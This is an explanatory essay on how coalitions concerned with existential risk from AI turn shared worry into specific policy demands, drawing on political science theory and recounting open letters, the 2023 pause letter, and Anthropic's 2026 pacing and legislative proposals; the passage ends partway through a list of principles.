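# How advocacy coalitions move from a shared concern about existential risk to specific policy positions

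## What separates a shared concern from a policy position?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual candidates, and a community of scientists, campaigners, donors and officials has formed around each. People in such a community can agree that the danger is real and still want different policies from a government. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone may favour a ban on the most capable systems, a licensing scheme, more money for technical research, or no law at all, because they think a law would give a rival country the lead.

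A policy position is a demand that specifies who must do what, under which conditions, and who will enforce it. One example is "Companies above a certain size must submit each new model to outside testers, and a regulator may fine those that don't," though a law would need much more detail. "Governments should take AI seriously" is too vague to qualify. An advocacy coalition is a group of people from different institutions who share beliefs about a policy area and coordinate to turn those beliefs into policy.

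### Beliefs and allies

That last term comes from the Advocacy Coalition Framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published in 1988 to explain policymaking on problems where goals conflict, experts disagree and several levels of government are involved. Sabatier and Christopher Weible restated the framework in *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007), and by then researchers had applied it in more than eighty case studies. Researchers still use and revise it, and Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025) collected eleven more case studies in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*.

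The framework's basic unit is the policy subsystem, which consists of everyone who regularly tries to influence one policy area in one territory, such as water policy in California. Researchers and journalists count as members alongside legislators, officials and lobbyists. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe these people as boundedly rational, meaning that they pursue goals but can process only so much information, so they rely on their existing beliefs to decide what to notice and how to interpret it.

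Those beliefs fall into three levels. Deep core beliefs are basic values and assumptions, such as how a person weighs liberty against equality, or markets against government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely give them up. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a single policy area. They cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, how much authority government should have over it, and what part experts and the public should play. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith listed eleven such components. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as one programme's detailed rules or budget, and people change them more readily because they need less evidence to do so.

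Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected allies to agree substantially on the policy core and less on secondary matters, so disagreement about a detail need not break up a coalition. People look for partners whose policy core resembles their own, and Sabatier and Weible suspected that preferences about the overall direction of policy "might be the stickiest glue" in a coalition. Around Lake Tahoe, the main division was between people who wanted to develop land and people who wanted to preserve it. But opposing coalitions can agree on details, and both camps might accept limits on building on steep, eroding slopes.

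Members of an advocacy coalition must share policy core beliefs and engage in what Sabatier and Weible call a "nontrivial degree of coordination". People who share only alarm about extinction don't meet that standard. The seriousness of a problem is one part of the policy core, and two people who are equally frightened can disagree about the cause, how far to trust government, and whose judgement should count. Signing the same statement doesn't amount to much coordination either, since even the weak kind that Sabatier and Weible describe involves watching what allies do and adjusting one's own strategy to fit. A frightened public or profession might give rise to one coalition, or to several that oppose each other.

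People who share a demand can still be divided. In a study of marine reserves off California, Weible and Sabatier found that recreational and commercial fishers were united against the reserves. But the two groups disagreed about what was causing the problem and coordinated in different patterns, which left a split inside the coalition.

The political scientist Edella Schlager criticised the framework in 1995, arguing that similar beliefs do not explain why anyone does the work of coordinating when others could do it for them. Weible later asked participants in the marine reserve dispute whom they sought to coordinate with, and the answers clustered by policy core belief. This is decent evidence that coalitions exist, though from only one policy area, but it does not answer the free-rider question. Sabatier and Weible conceded that nobody had yet tested their answers to that question. They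 also reported findings that count against the framework. Daniel Nohrstedt documented actors who traded away some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. In a study of offshore oil leasing, Jenkins-Smith and a colleague found that self-interest mattered more to groups organised for economic gain than to groups organised around a cause. That finding is relevant to AI, where some of the people warning of extinction run companies that sell the technology.

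Sabatier and Weible had in mind changes over a decade or more, and they distinguished mature subsystems, with long-established agencies and specialists, from nascent ones. Policy on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is nascent by that measure, so its coalitions may be less settled than the framework suggests.

### Putting the problem and the remedy into words

Sociologists of social movements have studied the same shift from worry to demand by looking at what activists tell other people. They call this work framing. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide it into three tasks. In diagnostic framing, activists identify a problem and say who or what is to blame. In prognostic framing, they propose a remedy and a plan for achieving it. In motivational framing, they give listeners reasons to join.

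Benford and Snow observe that people who agree on the nature of a problem often disagree about its source, as nuclear disarmament groups did in the 1980s. The source they identify matters for policy because it seems to narrow the remedies that look reasonable, a link Benford and Snow treat as likely but unsettled. If the danger from AI comes mainly from companies racing one another, a rule that slows all of them at once makes sense. If it comes mainly from terrorists getting hold of a model, better security around the models might be enough.

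People who agree on a problem can also disagree about how to solve it. Herbert Haines found that American opponents of the death penalty had formed two wings. Abolitionists worked to end capital punishment, while litigators tried to save individual clients. The two groups kept talking, and each recognised that it needed the other.

Benford found that disarmament activists used motivational framing that stressed the severity of the threat, its urgency, the chance that action would work, and duty. The more they emphasised severity and urgency, the less they themselves felt that anything could be done, so they relied more on duty. Anyone warning of extinction might recognise this problem.

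Advocacy groups may be more likely to succeed when they define a problem and its remedy specifically. The teaching text *The Role of Ideas* summarises a study by Daniel Cress and David Snow of fifteen organisations that campaigned for homeless people. In that study, clear diagnoses and remedies mattered more than any other factor in whether a group reached its goals. For example, a clear group would point to conditions in shelters and call on the agencies that ran them to fix those conditions, rather than name "homelessness" as the problem and blame "the government". The sample was small, however, and the groups with precise demands may have succeeded because they were better run in other ways.

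### Timing

Even a precise demand can go unmet for years. The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government, described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine solutions, often before anyone has a problem to attach them to. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the balance of power between parties. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and a favourable political climate coincide. Kingdon called the people who join the streams at such moments policy entrepreneurs.

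In the United States at the end of 2026, the politics stream was ahead of the policy stream, at least for the newest ideas. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation had largely stalled under Republicans who followed President Donald Trump's lead. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders wanted a bill, though the White House might well resist one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had called for "pacing", which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic then circulated a draft bill that didn't include pacing. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs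 team, as explaining that ideas like pacing were so new that his staff were still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language".

A window may open, in other words, on a demand that nobody has finished writing. (Windows are also much easier to spot afterwards, which limits Kingdon's scheme as a forecasting tool.)

### One worry, four demands

A single example makes the conversion Cimino describes easier to follow. The table lists four demands that a person worried about extinction from AI might make, each more specific than the one above it, and what a reader can learn from the wording alone.

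| Demand | Who must act | Instrument | Threshold | Enforcement | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from AI should be a priority | Nobody in particular | None | None | None | Nobody yet |
| Governments should slow frontier AI | Governments | Unstated | "Frontier", undefined | Unstated | Developers and their customers, by an unknown amount |
| Developers must assess risk before training | AI developers | A duty to assess | Unstated | Unstated | Developers, presumably |
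| A new model may not help build its successor for a fixed number of days | AI developers | A temporary ban on one use | A number of days; "new" undefined | Unstated | Developers, in lost time |

Few people have a reason not to sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, unless they find extinction far-fetched or think talk of it distracts from harms already under way. The head of an AI company can sign it, and so can someone who wants to shut that company down.

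People who agree that AI poses an existential risk can still object to slowing its development once governments have to act. Some worry about rivals abroad. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Others think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, co-sponsor of a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work), as saying that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

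The verb "slow" can also mean very different things. A ban prohibits a class of AI systems, a pause halts development for a time or until conditions are met, and pacing lets development continue at a lower speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. He and a supporter of a pause could both endorse the sentence in the table, but they would give a legislator different explanations of what it meant.

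A policy position that requires developers to assess risk must specify which developers it covers. Quartz (2026) reported that a framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A small company with an enormous model would be exempt, and anyone who thinks small companies can build dangerous models can oppose that exemption.

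Enforcement is another source of dispute. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the draft bill that Cimino was defending. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The threat had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, a kind of provision that Democrats have resisted.

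Amodei's later essay points to a stronger requirement. According to the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would assess risk when they start training a frontier model and when they begin using one internally, and authorities could block training as well as release if the risk to society was unacceptable. "Assess the risk" can therefore mean a report backed by a remote chance of a court order, or something close to a licence.

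Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, raise a more basic objection. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case review could end up giving reckless companies a stamp of approval. This objection applies only to proposals that rely on such assessments, not to the general call for governments to slow down.

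A long proposal can still fall short of a policy position. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI framework for describing the override of state law in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would carry out the assessments.

Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one, with an agency able to extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary trial of 14 days. Because the proposal specifies a length, its effect can be estimated. Gould and Bostock (2026) did this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might speed up. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers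 carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The exact figures deserve little trust because they come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, but the reason for the short delays doesn't depend on them.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) fears superintelligence at least as much as Amodei does, but is nearly speechless at how short 14 days is. An objection like his is possible only when a position includes a specific number. Developers can also accept risk assessments but resist a wait, because assessments only require staff, while waiting would make them lose their lead.

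Someone would also have to enforce the line between permitted and forbidden uses. During its own trial, Anthropic plans to keep using new models for safety and security research once it has judged them safe to use internally, but work on making a model safer can overlap with work on making it better. An inspector would need to see what the company's staff were doing day to day. Anthropic alone bears the cost of its 14 days. A federal statute would spread the cost to its American competitors but could not bind Chinese ones, so the objection about China would also apply to a requirement for a specific number of days.

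## Why does agreement about a danger not settle what to do about it?

Almost everyone wants to prevent human extinction, but far fewer people want a law that imposes a 60-day waiting period on AI developers. The political scientist Donald Stokes distinguished these two kinds of issue in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), which criticised a popular model of elections. In that model, voters and parties sit at points along a line, such as from more government to less, and each party moves to where the votes are. Stokes objected that many of the issues that decide elections don't fit on such a line. No party campaigns for more corruption, for example, so politicians argue about who is to blame for it and who would clean it up. He called an issue where everyone wants the same end a valence issue, and one where people want the government to do different things a position issue.

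Extinction is close to a pure valence issue, since almost everyone wants to avoid it, while a specific demand about AI is a position issue, on which people take different sides. But Stokes thought that only evidence, not logic, could settle whether voters treat a problem as one or the other. If one American party came to regard talk of extinction from AI as a hoax, the danger itself would become a position issue.

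People who want the same end can choose different means. Some differ in their values, such as how many years of medical progress they would give up for a little more safety. Even people with the same values can disagree because they make different forecasts.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a community agrees an unchecked race to superintelligence carries a 30% risk of extinction. Its members can campaign for a stop, or they can work on making development safer. If the campaign succeeds, a 5% risk remains, perhaps because somebody builds the system in secret. If it fails, the risk is still 30%. Working on safer development lowers the risk to 20%.

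Write s for the probability that the campaign succeeds. If the community campaigns, the risk in per cent is

5s + 30(1 − s) = 30 − 25s

and this is below 20 only if s is greater than 10/25, or 40%. Someone who gives a stop even odds should campaign for it. Someone who gives it one chance in four should work on safer development, and need not be any less frightened.

Now suppose that even a failed campaign does some good, because worried legislators pass a weaker law or companies take more care while the public is watching. If failure leaves a 22% risk instead of 30%, the overall risk becomes 22 − 17s percent. The threshold falls to 2/17, or about 12%, so a one-in-four chance of success is more than enough.

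Let S be the risk after a successful campaign, F the risk after a failed one, D the risk with safer development, and s the campaign's chance of success. When D lies between S and F, campaigning is better if s exceeds (F − D)/(F − S). If even a failed campaign left less risk than safer development, campaigning would be better whatever its chance of success.

| Person | Chance that the campaign succeeds | Risk if it fails | Risk if the community campaigns | Better choice |
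|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 30% | 23.75% | Safer development (20%) |
| B | 50% | 30% | 17.5% | Campaign for a stop |
| C | 25% | 22% | 17.75% | Campaign for a stop |

A and B disagree about how likely the campaign is to succeed, and A and C disagree about how bad failure would be. B and C would both join the campaign, but for different reasons. If a lost vote convinced B that the chance of success was only 25%, B would leave, while C, who never expected better odds, would stay.

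People can look up how often governments have banned profitable technologies, which helps them estimate the chance that a campaign for a ban will succeed. It is harder to estimate what is lost when a campaign fails, because nobody can observe what the same campaigners would have achieved in the same years by doing something else, so disagreement about that loss probably lasts longer.

A campaign's chance of success also depends on who joins. Suppose it is 20% with half the community behind it and 60% with everyone. With the original figures, and ignoring what the other half does, the smaller campaign leaves a 25% risk and the united one 15%. Safer development leaves a 20% risk, which is better than the smaller campaign but worse than the united one. People who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about what to do because they have different expectations of what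 others will do.

In practice, a community can pursue both courses at once, although a company may be less willing to share its safety problems with people who are trying to close it down. The sums also cover only extinction, so they leave out any benefits that a stop would delay. Still, much of the argument about AI, including whether one company or country should stop alone, is about what would follow a failed or partial stop.

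### Disputes in Austin

Robert Benford's *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993) is a case study of such disagreements among peace groups in Austin, Texas, in the 1980s. His *You Could Be the 100th Monkey* (1993) uses data from a four-year study to examine how disarmament activists explained their reasons for taking part.

Benford sorted the Austin disputes into diagnostic disputes about the problem, prognostic disputes about the remedy, and frame resonance disputes about "how reality should be presented so as to maximize mobilization". People who agree completely about the problem and the remedy can still disagree about how to present them.

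Peace groups often disagreed bitterly about what to blame for the nuclear threat. According to Benford and Snow, some traced it to moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or an outdated system of states, while others blamed the United States, the Soviet Union or both. *The Role of Ideas* describes the choice in Austin more simply, with some organisations wanting to focus on underlying causes, such as the power of the weapons industry, and others on the politicians and policies driving the arms race. A treaty might satisfy someone who blamed the two governments, but it would leave the weapons industry in business.

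Benford found disputes throughout the Austin movement. They affected how it was organised, how its groups got on with each other and how activists saw themselves as a group. He concluded that the disputes both harmed and helped the movement. A dispute could help, for example, by leading groups to specialise, as the abolitionists and litigators did in the campaign against the death penalty. Researchers have since reported similar findings about American labour unions, a Black feminist collective and the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s, so the pattern isn't limited to peace activists or the left.

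A community worried about extinction could argue for years without forming rival factions or splitting up. Kelsy Kretschmer, who has written about conflict among anti-nuclear activists, uses "factionalism" for serious, organised rivalry inside a movement or group, and "schism" for a formal break, as when members leave because they can't resolve a conflict.

People in the city who shared a fear of nuclear war still disagreed about plenty of things. We can't tell from one city how much damage the disputes did, because nobody knows how an equally large movement without them would have fared.

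Broadening a movement can produce further disputes. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied two West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s, proposed that activists who address more problems can appeal to more groups, if the problems plausibly belong together. But Benford and Snow also cite studies in which reaching out to new supporters led to quarrels over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Adding job losses and deepfakes to the concerns of a coalition against extinction from AI might give more people a reason to join, but it might also lead some of the original members to complain that the new ones had missed the point.

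Activists also choose remedies with their opponents in mind. During the Chinese democracy protests of 1989, students expected the state to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they carefully presented their demands as reforms. Benford and Snow note that hostile arguments can put activists on the defensive but often force them to clarify their proposals. Two groups with the same worry may make different demands partly because they are answering different critics.

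### Frames and ideologies

Sorting disputes into kinds doesn't explain why they happen. In 2000 the sociologists Oliver and Johnston complained in *What a Good Idea! Frames and Ideologies in Social Movement Research* that many researchers were using "frame" as another word for ideology. They defined an ideology as a system of ideas that joins a theory of how society works to values and to norms about how to act. A frame is narrower, and people with opposed ideologies can use the same one. Both sides of the American abortion debate, for example, frame the issue in terms of rights, one citing the fetus's right to life and the other a woman's right to control her own body.

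Oliver and Johnston said that most of the disputes in Benford's Austin study were part of a running battle between moderates, liberals and left-wing radicals. They thought the theories of society behind an argument mattered more than whether it concerned the diagnosis, the remedy or the presentation. They saw much the same three strands in a study of activists in Vancouver, where people who blamed injustice on the political and economic system were active in the most movements. They suggested that moderates and liberals take issues one at a time, while radicals connect them in a single critique.

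Oliver and Johnston's separation of theories from values is useful for thinking about AI. They argued that groups with the same values but different theories tend to look like branches of one movement, as socialists did when they disagreed about society but all opposed capitalism. Groups with similar theories can take opposite sides. A defender and an opponent of capitalism may give the same account of how markets work. Similarly, two people may both expect superintelligence within a few years, but one may want to stop it while the other wants a democracy to build it first.

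Ideology may also explain some of the differences in the worked example. A person who distrusts governments will probably rate the chance of an effective ban lower than a person who trusts them, so their apparent disagreement about s might come from their views of the state. A rough test is to see how each responds to new evidence. If several governments signed and enforced a ban on some dangerous kind of AI, someone whose only objection was feasibility should become more favourable to a wider stop, while someone who dislikes state power would look for another objection. Even this test can mislead. Oliver and Johnston point out that people who seem stubborn about one belief may be defending the core values tied to it, and that people who seem to waver may have sensibly revised their theory while keeping their values.

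Snow and Benford, in *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, replied that they had never proposed to abandon the concept of ideology, though they admitted they had glossed over how it relates to frames. They were interested in framing as something people do, such as arguing about how to interpret events, which a researcher can watch at a meeting. In their view, ideologies supply material for frames but don't determine them, partly because most people hold values that contradict each other.

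Snow and Benford did not respond to the criticism of the Austin study, and on that point Oliver and Johnston have the better case. The causes blamed in the nuclear debate, from moral decline to capitalism, read like a list of political outlooks. But Snow and Benford's reply helps explain why people with similar politics still have to argue about what to ask for, since being a liberal, for example, doesn't determine how long someone thinks a waiting period should last.

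Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, listed more than fifty frames that researchers had named, including a "killer drunk" frame and a "feuding neighbors" frame, and said that the word "frame" had become a cliché. More seriously, he argued that the research was circular, because researchers tended to start with a successful mobilisation, work backwards to what the activists had said and then credit the words with the success. Few had studied messages that failed. They also relied heavily on leading activists, newspaper stories and movement documents, so they learned much more about what leaders thought than about what ordinary members thought.

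Researchers have documented disputes over frames much better than they have shown that the most persuasive frame wins, and sometimes it doesn't. Benford and Snow report a study by Steve Valocchi of how the American civil rights movement came to adopt its language of rights. In his account, the choice was settled by internal battles, whose outcome depended on which organisations controlled funding, which ones political elites favoured and which ones those elites repressed.

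### Agreement without a shared reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) how people who disagree about theory can sometimes agree on a measure. For example, people may agree that the law should protect endangered species, although some think that humans owe a duty to nature, others worry about ecosystems, and others hope to find new medicines. Sunstein thought judges often worked this way because they have limited time and must reach decisions with colleagues who hold different philosophies.

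He also described the opposite case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone believes that murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. Signatories of a statement that the world should reduce the risk of extinction from AI share a principle in the same way. To pass a law, a coalition must agree on a specific measure, though its members can often support it for different reasons.

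Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). AI policy researchers seemed to have split between those concerned with present harms and those concerned with the long term. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies that would benefit both, while each kept its own outlook. One of their examples was protecting the integrity of public discourse. Someone worried about present harms might want this to protect elections, and someone worried about the long term might want it because a society that can't think clearly will handle later dangers badly.

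Support for mandatory outside testing of AI models could hold a similar group together. One supporter fears extinction, another fears that automated decisions will discriminate against job applicants, and a third runs a hospital and wants to know whether the software works. All three can sign a one-page letter asking for the requirement and lobby the same committee. But they agree on less than the policy core that allies share in the Advocacy Coalition Framework, so their alliance may be weaker.

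People can support the same AI testing bill without discussing their reasons, but their agreement can break down when they settle the details or bargain with opponents. If the testing agency can afford to examine only three things, the supporters have to rank their fears. If a test finds a problem, one supporter may want the agency to block the model, while a hospital manager wants a warning label. Suppose the bill's opponents offer to accept strict tests for catastrophic risks if the bill also cancels state laws against discrimination by algorithms. A supporter who fears extinction might accept, but one who fears discrimination would lose protection she already has.

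Success may also divide the coalition. Once the duty to test becomes law, the hospital manager has what he wanted and can stop campaigning, while the supporter who fears extinction may have thought of testing only as a first step towards licences. Some agreements also deserve to break, since, as Sunstein accepted, people can agree on an unjust or mistaken outcome and may need to argue about their underlying reasons to notice it.

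### Remedies in search of a problem

Sometimes the policy demand comes before the shared concern. Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons studied emissions trading, in which a government limits total pollution and companies buy and sell permits to pollute. They found that a network of environmental economists, consultants, think tanks and businesses had developed and promoted the instrument in a more or less coordinated way. Voß and Simons called such a network an instrument constituency because its members share support for a particular policy tool.

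In their account, a constituency holds together because its members expect the instrument to work better than the alternatives and to create jobs and standing for people like themselves. Businesses joined the network around emissions trading because they saw a promising market in permits. Members need not be acting in bad faith. An economist who has spent twenty years on permit markets may sincerely believe in them, while also gaining standing because officials consult her.

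A constituency can promote its policy instrument for one problem after another. The United States adopted a trading programme for sulphur dioxide in 1990 to reduce acid rain, and supporters of permit trading later promoted it as an answer to climate change. Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett describe this as solutions chasing problems. In Kingdon's terms, the constituency works mainly in the policy stream.

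A government may adopt one policy because organised groups support it, even if another would suit the problem better. Ready-made policies are still useful, because somebody has usually thought about the awkward details, and officials facing a sudden crisis rarely have time to start from nothing.

The same could happen with AI. A law requiring outside evaluation would bring work to evaluators, and someone who already favoured restricting chip exports for commercial reasons could present the restriction as protection against extinction. Either measure might be a good idea. But some of a coalition's supporters would then keep backing its measure even if the danger turned out to be small, and might not support a different one if the danger turned out to be worse than anyone had thought.

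## What have people worried about extinction from AI publicly asked for, and when?

For most of its history, the community worried about extinction from AI asked governments for very little. In the 2000s and 2010s, it mainly raised money for research and tried to convince other scientists that the problem was real. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in which AI researchers called for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund that work. In 2017, after a conference at Asilomar in California, researchers endorsed 23 principles. One called for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that can improve themselves, but nobody was responsible for checking whether developers followed it.

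The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) describes a two-part blog post that Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, arguing that people should fear superintelligence and regulate it. He suggested, among other things, that past a certain point, self-improving software should need a human's approval before each new round of improvement. The head of a rival company proposed something similar in 2026.

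### Two documents from the spring of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

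The signatories also asked labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers and policymakers would work on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability rules and public funding for safety research.

The letter's request came quite close to a policy position, because it specified who had to stop, what they had to stop doing, for how long, and who would step in if they refused. But "more powerful than GPT-4" had no measure attached, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so an inspector would have had trouble telling which projects to stop. Six months was also only a minimum, and the letter didn't specify whether the labs could start again if the protocols weren't ready by then.

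More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Altman did not sign, and said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the signatories were asking for too little. He argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. No leading company announced a pause.

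On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They addressed it to nobody in particular and asked for no specific action. The organisers wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

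The sentence was signed by several people who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. He thought superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet.

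The company heads did not commit to any policy by signing, but in December 2025 a Labour politician cited their comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a reason to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025).

Some people at the companies did have concrete ideas that spring. Eight days before the one-sentence statement, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested an international body for the most capable projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how much AI capability could grow each year. Such a limit is a form of what the industry began to call "pacing" more than three years later.

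### A ban with conditions

The Future of Life Institute's next big demand was more drastic. In October 2025 it released its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Companies were by then openly pursuing the technology, and Meta had named its new AI division after it that summer. More than 800 public figures had signed the statement when it appeared, and the ban was to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably (Kumar, 2025, *What is AI 'superintelligence' and why are global voices seeking to ban*). The other condition was strong public buy-in (Hunt, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*).

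In 2023 the institute had asked for a halt with a minimum length, but the new statement replaced that length with a test for when the halt could end. Neither part of the test is easy to apply, since somebody would have to decide which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus and what sort of poll shows public buy-in. Kumar reports that in a poll the institute published alongside the statement, only about 5% of Americans favoured developing superintelligence without regulation, while roughly three-quarters wanted robust regulation. People who want regulation don't necessarily want a ban, so the poll doesn't show how the public would vote on the statement.

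The varied signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Irish president Mary Robinson, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. Miotti also lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Hassabis came closest to explaining what might change his mind when, as Hunt recounts, he said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

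The statement had no named addressee, so people who wanted a law had to specify which government should act and how. In the LabourList article, published within about two months, a signatory called for a British bill that would prohibit the pursuit of superintelligence and set up a system for monitoring developers, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, as the likely regulator.

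### Anthropic moves from disclosure to pacing

Until 2026, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency, and it backed state bills that required companies to disclose how they managed risk. In June 2026, it asked for much more, in two directions.

On 4 June Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI systems were nearing recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds a better successor with little or no human help. They argued for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Scientific American noted that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics saw such announcements as a business strategy. The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't establish what Favaro and Clark believed.

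Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* the same month. He worried that existing government action was at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell an agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Outside experts would test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

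Amodei attributed the change to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had convinced him that the risks were no longer speculative. Anthropic had now made two requests in one month. Favaro and Clark wanted a worldwide slowdown but said little about how to achieve it. The legislative proposal included deadlines and an enforcer but no general slowdown.

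In July a group of employees published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used almost the same words for his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei later summarised the essay as a plan with three steps:

1. Companies should admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside inspectors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and industry should work together to govern the pace of AI.
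3. The United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on exports to that country.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. This was the only step a company could take alone, and also the most precise. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Musk replied that Amodei was right. Within days, the heads of three rival companies had endorsed the slogan, although its central demand didn't specify a number.

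The US and Chinese governments were less keen. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Trump refused because of competition with China, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the appeals "fearmongering". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, which is unlikely to have persuaded Beijing that the appeals were an invitation to cooperate.

Even the precise step proved hard to carry out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee would see, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

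### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's draft bill that autumn had left out pacing. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, addressed mainly to American legislators, with five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. The fullest lists of these principles are in Mynavi News and in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The Hot Air column is hostile, but its summary matches the neutral ones.

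1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess risk at the start of training and of internal use, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents to the public, but could share the most sensitive material with evaluators or regulators only.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also try to break the developer's protection of its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
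3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with employee-like access. They could be officials or licensed private inspectors, and Amodei's comparison is with bank supervision.
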